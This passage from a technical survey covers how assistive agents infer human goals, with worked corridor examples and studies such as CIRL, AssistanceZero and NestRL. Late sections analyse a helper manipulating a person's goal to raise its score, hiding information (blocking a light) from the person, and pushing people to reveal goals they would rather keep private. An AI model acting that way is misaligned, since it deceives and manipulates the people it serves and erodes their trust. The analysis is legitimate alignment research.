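| 1, right | 0.80 | Ask | 0.95 | Fetch the kit |
| 2, right | 0.92 | Fetch the kit | 0.99 | Fetch the kit |
| 3, left | 0.56 | Ask | 0.31 | Ask |
| 4, right | 0.83 | Ask | 0.91 | Fetch the kit |

After one step, the overconfident helper values fetching at 9, but fetching is worth only 6 and asking is worth 8. Too little confidence does less harm. A helper that assumes a reliability of 0.6 never assigns the kit a probability above 0.83, so it always asks. An unnecessary question loses at most 2, whereas fetching when the true probability is one half loses 8.

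The problem is worse still when the person's actual goal is missing from the helper's list. If the person is walking left to open a window, the helper can become 96 per cent sure that they want the toolbox and value fetching it at more than 9. It then brings the toolbox without asking the question that would have revealed the mistake.

Sometimes no amount of watching makes fetching better than asking. In the earlier example of a person who has the two ends reversed with probability 0.1, the helper's belief that the person wants the kit never rises above 0.9, so with these payoffs fetching is never better than asking. The value of asking also depends on how reliable the answer is. If people name their true goal only 19 times in 20, asking is worth 7 instead of 8, and the helper should fetch without asking once its belief is above 0.85.

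### Planning as if the doubt were about to end

A common shortcut, called QMDP, avoids planning over beliefs. The helper solves the ordinary MDP for each goal g, which gives the value Q_g(s,u) of each of its actions if g is the goal. It then averages these values, weighting each goal by its probability:

Q(s,u) = Σ b(g) Q_g(s,u).

Each Q_g assumes that the helper will know the goal from the next step on, so their average does too. In the corridor, this makes watching for a step appear to be worth 9 at any belief, because the helper expects to fetch the right item afterwards. Asking is worth 8, so the helper never asks as long as the penalty for a step of delay is smaller than the penalty for a question. At a belief of 0.56, it watches when it should ask. At 0.92, it still watches, although fetching is worth 8.4 and watching is actually worth only about 7.7. It fetches only when its belief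 is above 0.95, which takes three consecutive steps right.

*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) explains that such planners assign no value to gaining information, and describes a class of useful information-gathering actions that they never take. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) accepts this limitation for a robot that moves partly under a user's control. It assumes the user gives inputs all the time, so the robot learns about the goal without taking actions to gather information. Frequent questions would also probably frustrate the user, and the shortcut is fast enough for the robot to react to each input. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses the same shortcut for an assistant that infers goals from instructions as well as actions.

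These are good reasons when the person's next few actions will reveal the goal anyway. They don't apply to a person who has stopped to think, or to one who may have the ends reversed, because watching longer won't show what either wants.

### Doors, recipes and folders

Fern and colleagues proved that a simple method does well when wrong help is harmless. In their restricted model, the helper makes one offer before each of the person's actions. The person always accepts an offer that suits their goal, ignores any other without penalty, and never acts against their goal. The helper keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done. For each possible offer, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals that the offer suits, then makes the offer with the highest total.

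Every refusal then rules out the goals that the offer would have suited, which together held at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely goals, the person can refuse at most three offers. More generally, the average number of refusals is at most the entropy of the prior, a measure of uncertainty that equals 3 bits for eight equally likely goals and is lower when some are more likely than others. The guarantee doesn't cover the corridor, where a wrong item carries a penalty of 10 and the person steps the wrong way one time in five.

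Fern and colleagues tested more general methods on 12 computer science graduate students, who played two games. In the doorman game, the player crosses a grid of 49 squares to collect something such as wood, food or gold, and has to open a door to enter each square. The helper doesn't know what the player is collecting, but can open one door before each turn. Players took 51 per cent fewer actions with one version of the helper, and 55 per cent fewer with another, than the minimum needed without help. Opening doors at random would reduce the number of actions by 25 per cent, and a helper that knew the goal would reduce it by 78 per cent, so inferring the goal gave about half of the possible improvement over opening doors at random.

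In the kitchen game, the player's goal was one of eight recipes. The helper could fetch, mix and heat ingredients, but it could not pour them, because pouring could not be undone. A helper using QMDP saved 54 per cent of the actions. Another version, which chose each action as if the person would do everything after it alone, saved 64 per cent. Fern and colleagues observed that the QMDP helper waited until one recipe was much more likely than the rest, while the other acted sooner. This is probably because QMDP overvalues waiting, as it did in the corridor. The experiment did not include a helper that ignored the player's goal, so it doesn't show how much of the saving came from inference.

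With simulated players in the doorman game, searching three steps ahead raised the saving from 54 to 62 per cent but increased the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen, it made no significant difference. The doorman result may overstate the benefit, because the search used exactly the policy that controlled the simulated players. None of the helpers could ask questions. Fern and colleagues expected a small amount of search to be enough to handle questions, but did not test this.

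The helper also learns how each person acts. It starts with probabilities from a Boltzmann choice model and treats them as if they came from a set number of past actions. Suppose a starting estimate of 0.8 counts as ten steps, eight of them towards the goal. If the person then takes ten real steps in the same situation, only six of them towards the goal, the estimate becomes 14 out of 20, or 0.70. This gradually corrects an overconfident model, but the helper has to find out the true goal at the end of each task.

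The third test was closer to ordinary office work. The user's goal was to open or save a file in one of 226 computer folders, and the helper suggested three folders at a time. Fern and colleagues used 810 recorded requests but simulated the user's response to the suggestions. Each request took 1.37 clicks with an existing system that made one set of suggestions, compared with 2.6 with the standard Windows dialogue. Treating ignored suggestions as evidence and suggesting again lowered the figure only to 1.34. Allowing for folders the user hadn't opened before, without that change, lowered it to 1.32, and both changes together lowered it to 1.23.

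### Four kinds of co-worker

A colleague's goal can also be a preferred way of working. In *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) studied a task in which an industrial robot holds a box while a person refinishes one side of the box. People want the box in different places and at different angles. The researchers assumed that a few types of worker would cover most of these preferences, so the robot would only need to infer a new person's type.

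Fifteen people first did the task while telling the robot how to move. A version of expectation-maximization (EM) grouped their recordings by how likely each action was to follow the one before it, and assigned each recording to one group instead of weighting it across several. The four resulting types differed in whether the box went left or right and whether the robot lowered and tilted it. For each type, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) then found a reward function whose best policy produced average features similar to those in the recordings.

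The helper's POMDP combined 726 visible box positions with four hidden types, giving 2,904 states. This was small enough for an approximate solver that plans over beliefs, so the researchers didn't need the QMDP shortcut. However, they specified the link between hand movements and types themselves instead of learning it from the recordings. The learned rewards therefore determined what the robot did for each type, but not how it recognised the type.

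Another 36 people then worked with the robot from four assigned positions, and the researchers analysed the results of 30. The task took an average of 107.4 seconds when participants told the robot aloud how to move, 111.4 seconds when the robot used types and rewards that an expert had written by hand after watching the demonstrations, and 102.8 seconds when it used the learned types and rewards. These differences weren't statistically significant. The robot with learned rewards was significantly faster than voice control in two of the positions, where people had trouble working out how to move the box. It was slower at the far left, where a few commands were enough.

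Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used learned rewards than when they gave the commands, which is unsurprising because a robot that waits for commands can't anticipate anything. More informatively, they found the robot more responsive with the learned rewards than with the expert's. Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute this to the grouping, because the expert sorted people by where they stood at the end of the task, while the algorithm used the whole sequence of actions. The study didn't include a robot that moved by itself without inferring a person's type, so it can't show how much the inference contributed. The assigned positions also largely determined participants' preferences, which made those preferences easier to recognise than those of workers who could stand where they liked.

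### Too many goals to list

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a helper for a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In Minecraft, a block-building computer game, a person builds a house from a plan the helper cannot see. The building area has 1,100 positions, and each can hold one of ten block types, including air. Each correct placement or removal earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1.

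There are too many possible houses for a helper to store a probability for each, so AssistanceZero uses a neural network that takes both players' actions so far as input and predicts how likely each block type is at each position in the finished house. This prediction takes 11,000 numbers. The network also predicts the person's next action. To choose an action, the helper runs a tree search that simulates sequences of its actions, draws the person's responses from the network's predictions, and averages the reward over the predicted block types. It predicts the house again after each simulated response. The search can therefore account for what the helper may learn about the goal later, without assuming, as QMDP does, that the helper will soon know everything.

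Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a widely used trial-and-error method that has to learn to predict the goal and act on it at the same time. Early in training, most of the blocks PPO's helper placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well without the search, choosing actions directly from the trained network, so the search mattered mainly in training.

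The choice of simulated person mattered too. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models with the recordings. The two models that only maximised reward, one of which approximates Boltzmann choice, predicted real actions far worse than models trained to imitate people. They also finished nearly the whole house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80 per cent. Helpers trained with these two models did worst when paired with the other models. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which finished 75 per cent in the same time.

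In the final study, 16 people each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with a helper trained to imitate an expert assistant, and with an experienced human player, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating helper 1.7 and the human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. In simulation, AssistanceZero reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179, while the imitating helper reduced them only to 241.

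This is the best evidence among these systems that a helper can be useful to real people when it can't list their goals. But it doesn't isolate the effect of goal inference, because the two artificial helpers also differed in how they learned to act. The imitating helper learned from only nine sessions of expert assistance, and more sessions might have improved it.

Participants were especially impressed by how the helper learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person removed a block, it removed the other extra blocks itself. Mistakes do little harm in this game. If a right block gains 1, a wrong block loses 1, and p is the probability that the block is right, placing it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the helper gains on average when p is above 0.5. The helper in the corridor needs 0.9 because a wrong item does much more harm and it can ask instead. When the person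 can easily undo a mistake, the helper can act on a guess and learn from the person's reaction instead of asking.

### Language models as helpers

A language model can make both the predictions and the plans without any training on the task. Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues tested this in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026). A robot and a person built a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each had a private picture of how the structure should look from their own side, and the result had to match both. There were four candidates for the person's picture, but the researchers used only three.

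For each candidate, the language model predicts what a person with that picture would do. It then rates how well the person's actual moves fit these predictions, and the robot uses the ratings as likelihoods in Bayes' rule. This is inverse planning with a language model in place of the planner, so the method's accuracy depends on how well the model predicts people. The language model also proposes the robot's moves, and an ordinary program rejects any that are physically impossible.

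Five graduate students worked with three versions of the robot. They completed every task with the first two, averaging 5.2 steps when the robot inferred their goals and 6.4 when the same system ran without goal inference. The third version used a policy trained by reinforcement learning with another artificial player. Only one student finished with it. The other four gave up in frustration after 8 to 14 steps, so its average of 10.2 steps isn't a completion time. Average trust scores were 84.9 with goal inference, 81.1 without it and 57.1 for the reinforcement learning policy.

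The useful comparison is between the first two versions, because they differ only in goal inference. But with five people, the gap of 1.2 steps between them could easily be due to chance. The robot also updated its belief only once every two steps, so it made just two updates in a typical task. In simulations without people, two language-model players succeeded in only 6 of 10 attempts, while two players trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in all 10. People may therefore have made up for some of the language model's planning errors.

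This robot could ask for clarification, but its questions did not depend on how confident it was. Mangalindan and colleagues left that to future work. Language models may not ask unless told to. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), models received only some of a person's goals in a planning problem and had to name them all. None of the models asked a question unprompted. The strongest model found 88 per cent of the goals in one set of problems, but on average the models got every goal right in well under half of the cases, and a helper that misses one goal may do the wrong thing.

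Laidlaw and colleagues suggest this happens because developers often train these models to produce single replies that people rate highly, which does little to reward asking a question that would make later replies more useful. They propose training on whole conversations in which the user's task is at first hidden from the model.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the fetch-or-ask calculation to conversation. Its assistant represents the possible intentions in ordinary language and uses a model of the user to judge whether a question is worth asking. In tests, this model deliberately differs from the simulated user that answers the questions. This is more realistic than giving the helper an exact model of the simulated user, because no helper has an exact model of a real user.

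## When the person reacts to the helper

A person who is walking towards the first-aid kit may turn back when they see a helper set off to fetch it. The helper then sees the person walk away from the kit precisely because it guessed their goal correctly. None of the filters so far allows for this. They assume that a person's action depends only on their goal and position, and that the goal switches at a fixed rate. In a team, the action also depends on what the person expects the helper to do, and a switch of goal can be a response to what the helper has just done. Let u be the helper's last action and c the person's expectation about its next ones. The filter becomes

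bₜ(g) ∝ π_g(aₜ|sₜ,cₜ) Σ T(g|g′,uₜ₋₁) bₜ₋₁(g′).

The helper knows u because u is its own action, but c is one more thing it cannot see.

In the corridor with a switching probability of 0.1, two steps right gave a belief of 0.92 that the person wanted the kit, and a step left lowered it to 0.56. Suppose the helper set off for the kit just before that step left. Suppose also that a person who wants the kit turns back half the time on seeing the helper go for it. The step left then has probability 0.5 instead of 0.2 if the person wants the kit, and the belief should fall only to 0.76. A helper that ignores its own effect would lower its belief to 0.56 and might stop. The person would then have to set off for the kit again, and the two could keep starting and stopping in turn.

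A person's expectations about the helper can affect their actions even before the helper moves. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) uses a small grid in which a corner gives a reward of 1 to a player who wants it, but only if a second player comes too. The centre gives 0.2 to anyone who goes alone. A player who thinks the other will come with probability p should choose the corner only if p is above 0.2. If p is lower, the player goes to the centre even though the corner's reward is five times as large, and an observer that ignores the player's expectation wrongly infers that they prefer the centre.

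### Demonstrations that teach

A person who knows that the helper is learning from them has a reason to act differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Only the person knows the reward function, but both players receive the reward it assigns. Both also see the state of the world and each other's actions. Unlike the hidden-goal MDP in the last section, CIRL treats the person as a second decision-maker who can choose to teach.

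In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ. The helper initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person makes two items while the helper watches, and the helper then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

A person acting alone would make two staples whenever θ is below 0.5. The helper would infer that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples. If θ is actually 0.49, the person would rather have 50 of each, which they can get by making one of each themselves.

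| Person makes | Worth to the person | Helper then makes | Worth to the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

By giving up 0.02, the person gains 4.1. In general, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so the person should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone acting alone would have a reason to make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, where the other choices are just as good. The best demonstration therefore often differs from the best way to act alone, even when the helper expects the person to act as if alone.

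Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this on a grid, where a simulated person steered a robot for half the time and the robot then continued alone from a random place. When the person acted as if alone, they went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. When teaching, the person also visited the other good areas. Over 500 random reward functions, teaching gave the robot significantly better estimates and better results. It worked best when the robot expected a moderate number of mistakes. If the robot expects perfect behaviour, many different rewards would lead to the same path, so the teacher can't show the robot which one is right.

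The game is also easier to solve than most games with private information. Because only the reward function is private, the pair's problem reduces to a single POMDP, and the helper needs to remember only its current belief about the reward. But this solution assumes that the person and the helper agree on their policies beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call that clearly infeasible in reality and leave open how two independent parties would come to agree.

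Without such an agreement, the helper can mistake an ordinary action for a lesson. Suppose a shelf has a red mug at its left end and a blue one at its right, and the person is equally likely to want the red mug, the blue mug or either one. A person who would take either mug always walks straight ahead. A person who wants a particular mug walks straight ahead 60 per cent of the time if they are just walking, but only 10 per cent of the time if they are trying to show the helper which one they want. When the person walks straight ahead, a helper that expects ordinary behaviour gives "either" a probability of 1/2.2, or 0.45. A helper that expects a lesson gives it 1/1.2, or 0.83, and is likely to bring whichever mug is nearer.

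Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person literal if they simply pursue their objective, and pedagogic if they act to teach a helper that takes them literally. They proved that a helper does worse when it expects teaching from a literal person than when it takes a pedagogic person literally. With a literal person, a literal helper does at least as well as any other because it has the right model of the person. If the person then starts to teach that helper, they do so only because teaching improves the result. A helper that is unsure whether a person is teaching should therefore take their actions literally.

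### Partners unlike people

People also adapt to a partner who isn't trying to learn anything. Much of the evidence comes from Overcooked, a computer game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and try to serve as many dishes as they can. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version of it to test artificial partners. Agents trained with copies of themselves in effect assumed that a partner would play as they did. They did very well with those copies, but with a model of human play they did significantly worse than agents trained for that model. The pattern was the same, though weaker, when the agents were paired with real people.

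Training a helper with more varied partners helps only if some of them want what the person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. The helper had practised with partners who had different habits but all made onion soup. It ignored the person's tomatoes and went on adding onions, and the mixed soup was worth nothing.

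Scores on the original Overcooked game are no longer a good guide to what remains difficult. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a method that, in one kitchen layout, scored higher with people than an expert human partner did. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) still call Overcooked a standard benchmark, but they use a harder version in which the two cooks have to settle on one of three recipes without talking. The original game is also a limited test of goal inference, because both players already know that the goal is to serve soup.

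### Learning rewards from a team that adapts

Recordings of a team raise a similar difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A medic who waits beside an injured person may like waiting, or may expect a colleague to come and help lift the person. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, don't assume that teammates know each other's rewards. For each member, their method first applies Bayes' rule to a short list of possible reward functions to work out what that member could have concluded about the other at every step. It then fits the member's own reward function, assuming that the member acted on those beliefs.

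The test was a simulated rescue in which a medic and an explorer had to be in the same place to evacuate a victim. When the method assumed that each member believed the other had goals opposite to their real ones, its estimates never settled. When it used a list of plausible rewards that didn't include the true ones, the fitted rewards still reproduced the team's behaviour fairly well.

The estimated rewards were less accurate. The medic's true weights were 0.63 for evacuating victims and 0.03 for waiting, but the method estimated 0.25 and 0.27 respectively, even when it knew the explorer's true rewards. Wu and colleagues point out that the medic has to wait for the explorer before an evacuation, which explains why waiting appears valuable. But a helper that relied on these weights would treat waiting as about as valuable to the medic as evacuating victims, and might not hurry to join the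 medic. The method has not yet been tested on recordings of real people, whose true rewards nobody could check in this way.

### Models of models

The helper's best action now depends on what the person expects, which depends on what the person thinks the helper believes about them, and so on. An interactive POMDP represents this by adding a model of the person, consisting of a belief and a policy, to the hidden state. When the person acts, the helper gives more weight to the candidate models under which that action was likely. It must also update the belief inside each model, because the person has been watching the helper too.

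The models form levels, starting with level 0, where an agent thinks only about the world. A level-1 agent considers what a level-0 partner will do, and a level-2 agent considers what a level-1 partner will do. The observers in the earlier sections are at level 1, since they model a person who ignores them. A person who teaches such an observer is at level 2, and a helper that expects this teaching is at level 3.

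The number of possible beliefs grows so quickly with each level that a model can include only a limited number of levels. Suppose the helper's belief that the person wants the kit can take only the 11 values 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The person's belief about the helper's belief assigns a probability to each of those values. If these probabilities are also in tenths, there are 184,756 possible beliefs. If the helper has to hold a belief about both the person's goal and the person's belief, again in tenths, there are more than 10⁴⁹ possible beliefs.

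Biswas and colleagues stop at level 2 and cite evidence from psychology that people reason about each other only to a limited depth. Milli and Dragan's result is another reason to stop early, because a helper that reasons more deeply than the person does can read meaning into actions that have none. But a level-2 helper will misjudge a person who reasons one step further than it expects.

NestRL approximates these levels through training instead of calculating the beliefs. Biswas and colleagues first wrote fixed level-0 players, each committed to a recipe. They trained level-1 players to adapt to these, then froze the level-1 players and trained the helper with them, which prevented the two sides from developing private signals together. By contrast, players trained together succeeded every time with their training partners but only 19 per cent of the time with unfamiliar partners.

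During training, level-1 players learned to wait and see which recipe their partner chose, and the helper, having practised with partners who wait, learned to choose first. With adaptive partners it hadn't met, the helper succeeded in 82 per cent of episodes, compared with 63 per cent for the same design trained only with fixed partners. The same change in training raised the success rates of five other designs from 35–56 per cent to 68–92 per cent. The training therefore mattered more than the design, and three of the five outperformed NestRL's own design.

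Twenty-five people then played with the NestRL helper and with PACE, the strongest of the earlier methods. They completed 79.6 per cent of episodes with NestRL and 52.0 per cent with PACE, and their success improved over a round only with NestRL. They also felt less time pressure with NestRL and rated it as more adaptive. This is good evidence that practising with partners who adapt makes a helper better at working with people. The results do not show whether the helper can infer what people want, because all three recipes earned the same reward, and Biswas and colleagues leave hidden preferences to future work.

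### Making the next move revealing

A helper can also use its influence to find out the person's goal sooner. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, who also ran the study of cooks who switch recipes, developed this idea further in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (September 2026). They look for "critical decision points", situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. To find them, the robot compares the probabilities of the person's next action under every pair of goals and adds up the differences.

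Suppose the person is making either a salad or a stew, and both need kale. If the robot puts some of the vegetables into a bowl now, it may have guessed the wrong recipe. If it instead fetches the remaining ingredients that both recipes need, the person can only put the kale in the bowl or the pan, and either action reveals the recipe. At each turn, the robot looks four actions ahead and prefers sequences that serve many recipes and lead to a revealing choice by the person, as finishing the shared jobs first does here.

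In simulation, the person and the robot took turns to make one of 30 meals, which needed 18.7 steps on average. The table shows how many unnecessary steps each method added.

| How the robot chose its actions | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Useful for many recipes and revealing | 0.70 |
| Most informative for its current belief | 7.02 |
| Revealing, but ignoring earlier actions | 9.46 |
| Best for the recipe it thought most likely | 11.0 |

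The robot that looked only for information often did things that didn't help the cook, such as fetching an onion for a smoothie. The new method typically made its last wrong guess around the middle of the task, earlier than the others. In two runs on a real robot, with one of the researchers as the cook, it added one extra step in one run and three in the other, while the other methods added seven to ten.

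The large differences in the table would probably be smaller in a real kitchen. The simulated cooks made no mistakes and never changed their minds, and the robot had learned to predict recipes from 300,000 correct sequences for the same 30 meals. A real cook who put the kale in the wrong container at a critical decision point would mislead the robot when it relies most on the cook's actions.

Ghose and colleagues also used the method in a game of hide-and-seek, where a robot drove its opponent towards places that would reveal their route. It caught them faster than robots that explored at random or simply chased them. The technique therefore doesn't depend on the person's cooperation, so it could reveal goals that people would rather keep private.

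### Changing what the person wants

A helper that acts first can also change the goal it is trying to infer. In NestRL's simulations, the partner took up the helper's recipe in 84 per cent of the episodes in which the helper led. Suppose a real person is equally likely to prefer either of two recipes, always joins in if the helper starts their favourite, and joins in 84 per cent of the time if it starts the other. When the person joins in, the probability that the helper started their favourite rises only from 0.50 to 1/1.84, or 0.54. If people working alone choose their favourite nine times out of ten, a helper that ignored its own influence would wrongly put that probability at 0.90.

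The helper may also be able to raise its score by changing the person's goal. Suppose it earns 10 points for bringing the right item, but loses 4 for fetching the kit or 1 for fetching the toolbox. If the designers score the helper by what the person wants at the end, persuading someone who came for the kit to want the toolbox raises the score from 6 to 9. CIRL rules this out by treating the reward function as fixed from the start. But people do change their minds for good reasons, sometimes because of what a colleague shows them. A designer who lets the goal change therefore has to decide which changes count, and the person's later behaviour isn't enough to decide this.

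### Hiding things from the person

Even a helper that shares the person's fixed reward function can have a reason to withhold information from them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies games like CIRL in which the person and the helper may each see only part of the environment. It defines a helper's action as interfering if another available action would give the person a more informative view of the world.

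An office example shows why a helper might block a person's view. Tea is at the left end of the corridor and coffee is at the right, and a light shows that the coffee has run out. The helper has a spare jar, but refilling the machine reduces the reward by 2. People are equally likely to prefer either drink, and they get a reward of 10 from their favourite and 4 from the other. Anyone who sees the light goes left, so the helper can't tell from their walk which drink they prefer. If the helper stands in front of the light, people who prefer coffee go right, and the helper can refill the machine only for them.

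| What the helper does | Coffee drinker gets | Tea drinker gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the light visible and does nothing | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Refills the machine every time | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hides the light and refills if the person goes right | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Hears what the person wants and refills if needed | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Hiding the light is better than either form of help in the first two rows of the table. The helper has no reason to hide it if the person can say what they want without a penalty, or if the coffee drinker knows about the jar and walks right despite the light, as a signal. But if asking a question carries a penalty of 2, as it did in the last section, asking lowers the average to 7 and hiding the light is again the better choice. The paper also considers what happens when the two can communicate. The table leaves out how the person would feel on discovering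 the trick, and whether they would trust what they see the next time. A designer who wants to prevent such behaviour can forbid it or keep the penalty for asking small.

### Asking, showing and correcting

Unlike a passive observer, a helper can ask the person about their goal, and the last section showed when a question is worth asking. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023) adds text and speech to Overcooked so that players can talk while they cook. But people rarely state their whole goal. Ghose and colleagues point out that someone who asks for oatmeal hasn't said whether they want it with milk or water, or with which toppings. The helper can use the request to shorten its list of possible goals and the person's actions to choose among those that remain.

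The helper can also show what it intends to do, which makes the person's expectation c less uncertain. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a version of Overcooked that displays the artificial player's predicted moves as a trail of arrows. A robot without a screen can signal its intentions through its movements. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, call a plan legible if an observer can easily tell its goal from the alternatives.

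Their method models how the person infers the helper's goal. For each goal, it divides the cost of the lowest-cost plan by the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the helper's actions so far. Suppose the helper stands three steps from each end of the corridor and takes one step right, towards the kit. The ratio is 3/3 = 1 for the kit and 3/5 = 0.6 for the toolbox, because a helper going to the toolbox would now take five steps in all. The method then assigns each goal a probability that grows exponentially with its ratio. With a temperature of 0.2, which plays the role of 1/β, the person should be 88 per cent sure that the helper is going for the kit.

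The helper can choose the plan that makes this probability high early on, though this sometimes means a longer route. It has to calculate the probability from the person's beliefs about the robot, which may be wrong. For example, someone who doesn't know that the robot can't lift the toolbox will still consider the toolbox a possible goal. Persiani and Hellström cite an earlier study by Dragan and colleagues in which people had to respond to a robot arm's goal as it moved. Legible movements made the work more fluent and gave people a stronger sense of collaboration.

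Once the person can see what the helper is doing, they can correct it, as the players did when they removed a block from AssistanceZero's walls. If they don't object, their silence is evidence that the helper is right. In the example at the start of this section, the helper was going to get the first-aid kit and believed with probability 0.76 that the person wanted it. Suppose it calls out "I'm getting the first-aid kit", and that people object nine times out of ten when the helper is wrong and once in 20 when it is right. If the person says nothing, the probability rises to 0.97. This assumes that the person heard the helper and feels free to object.
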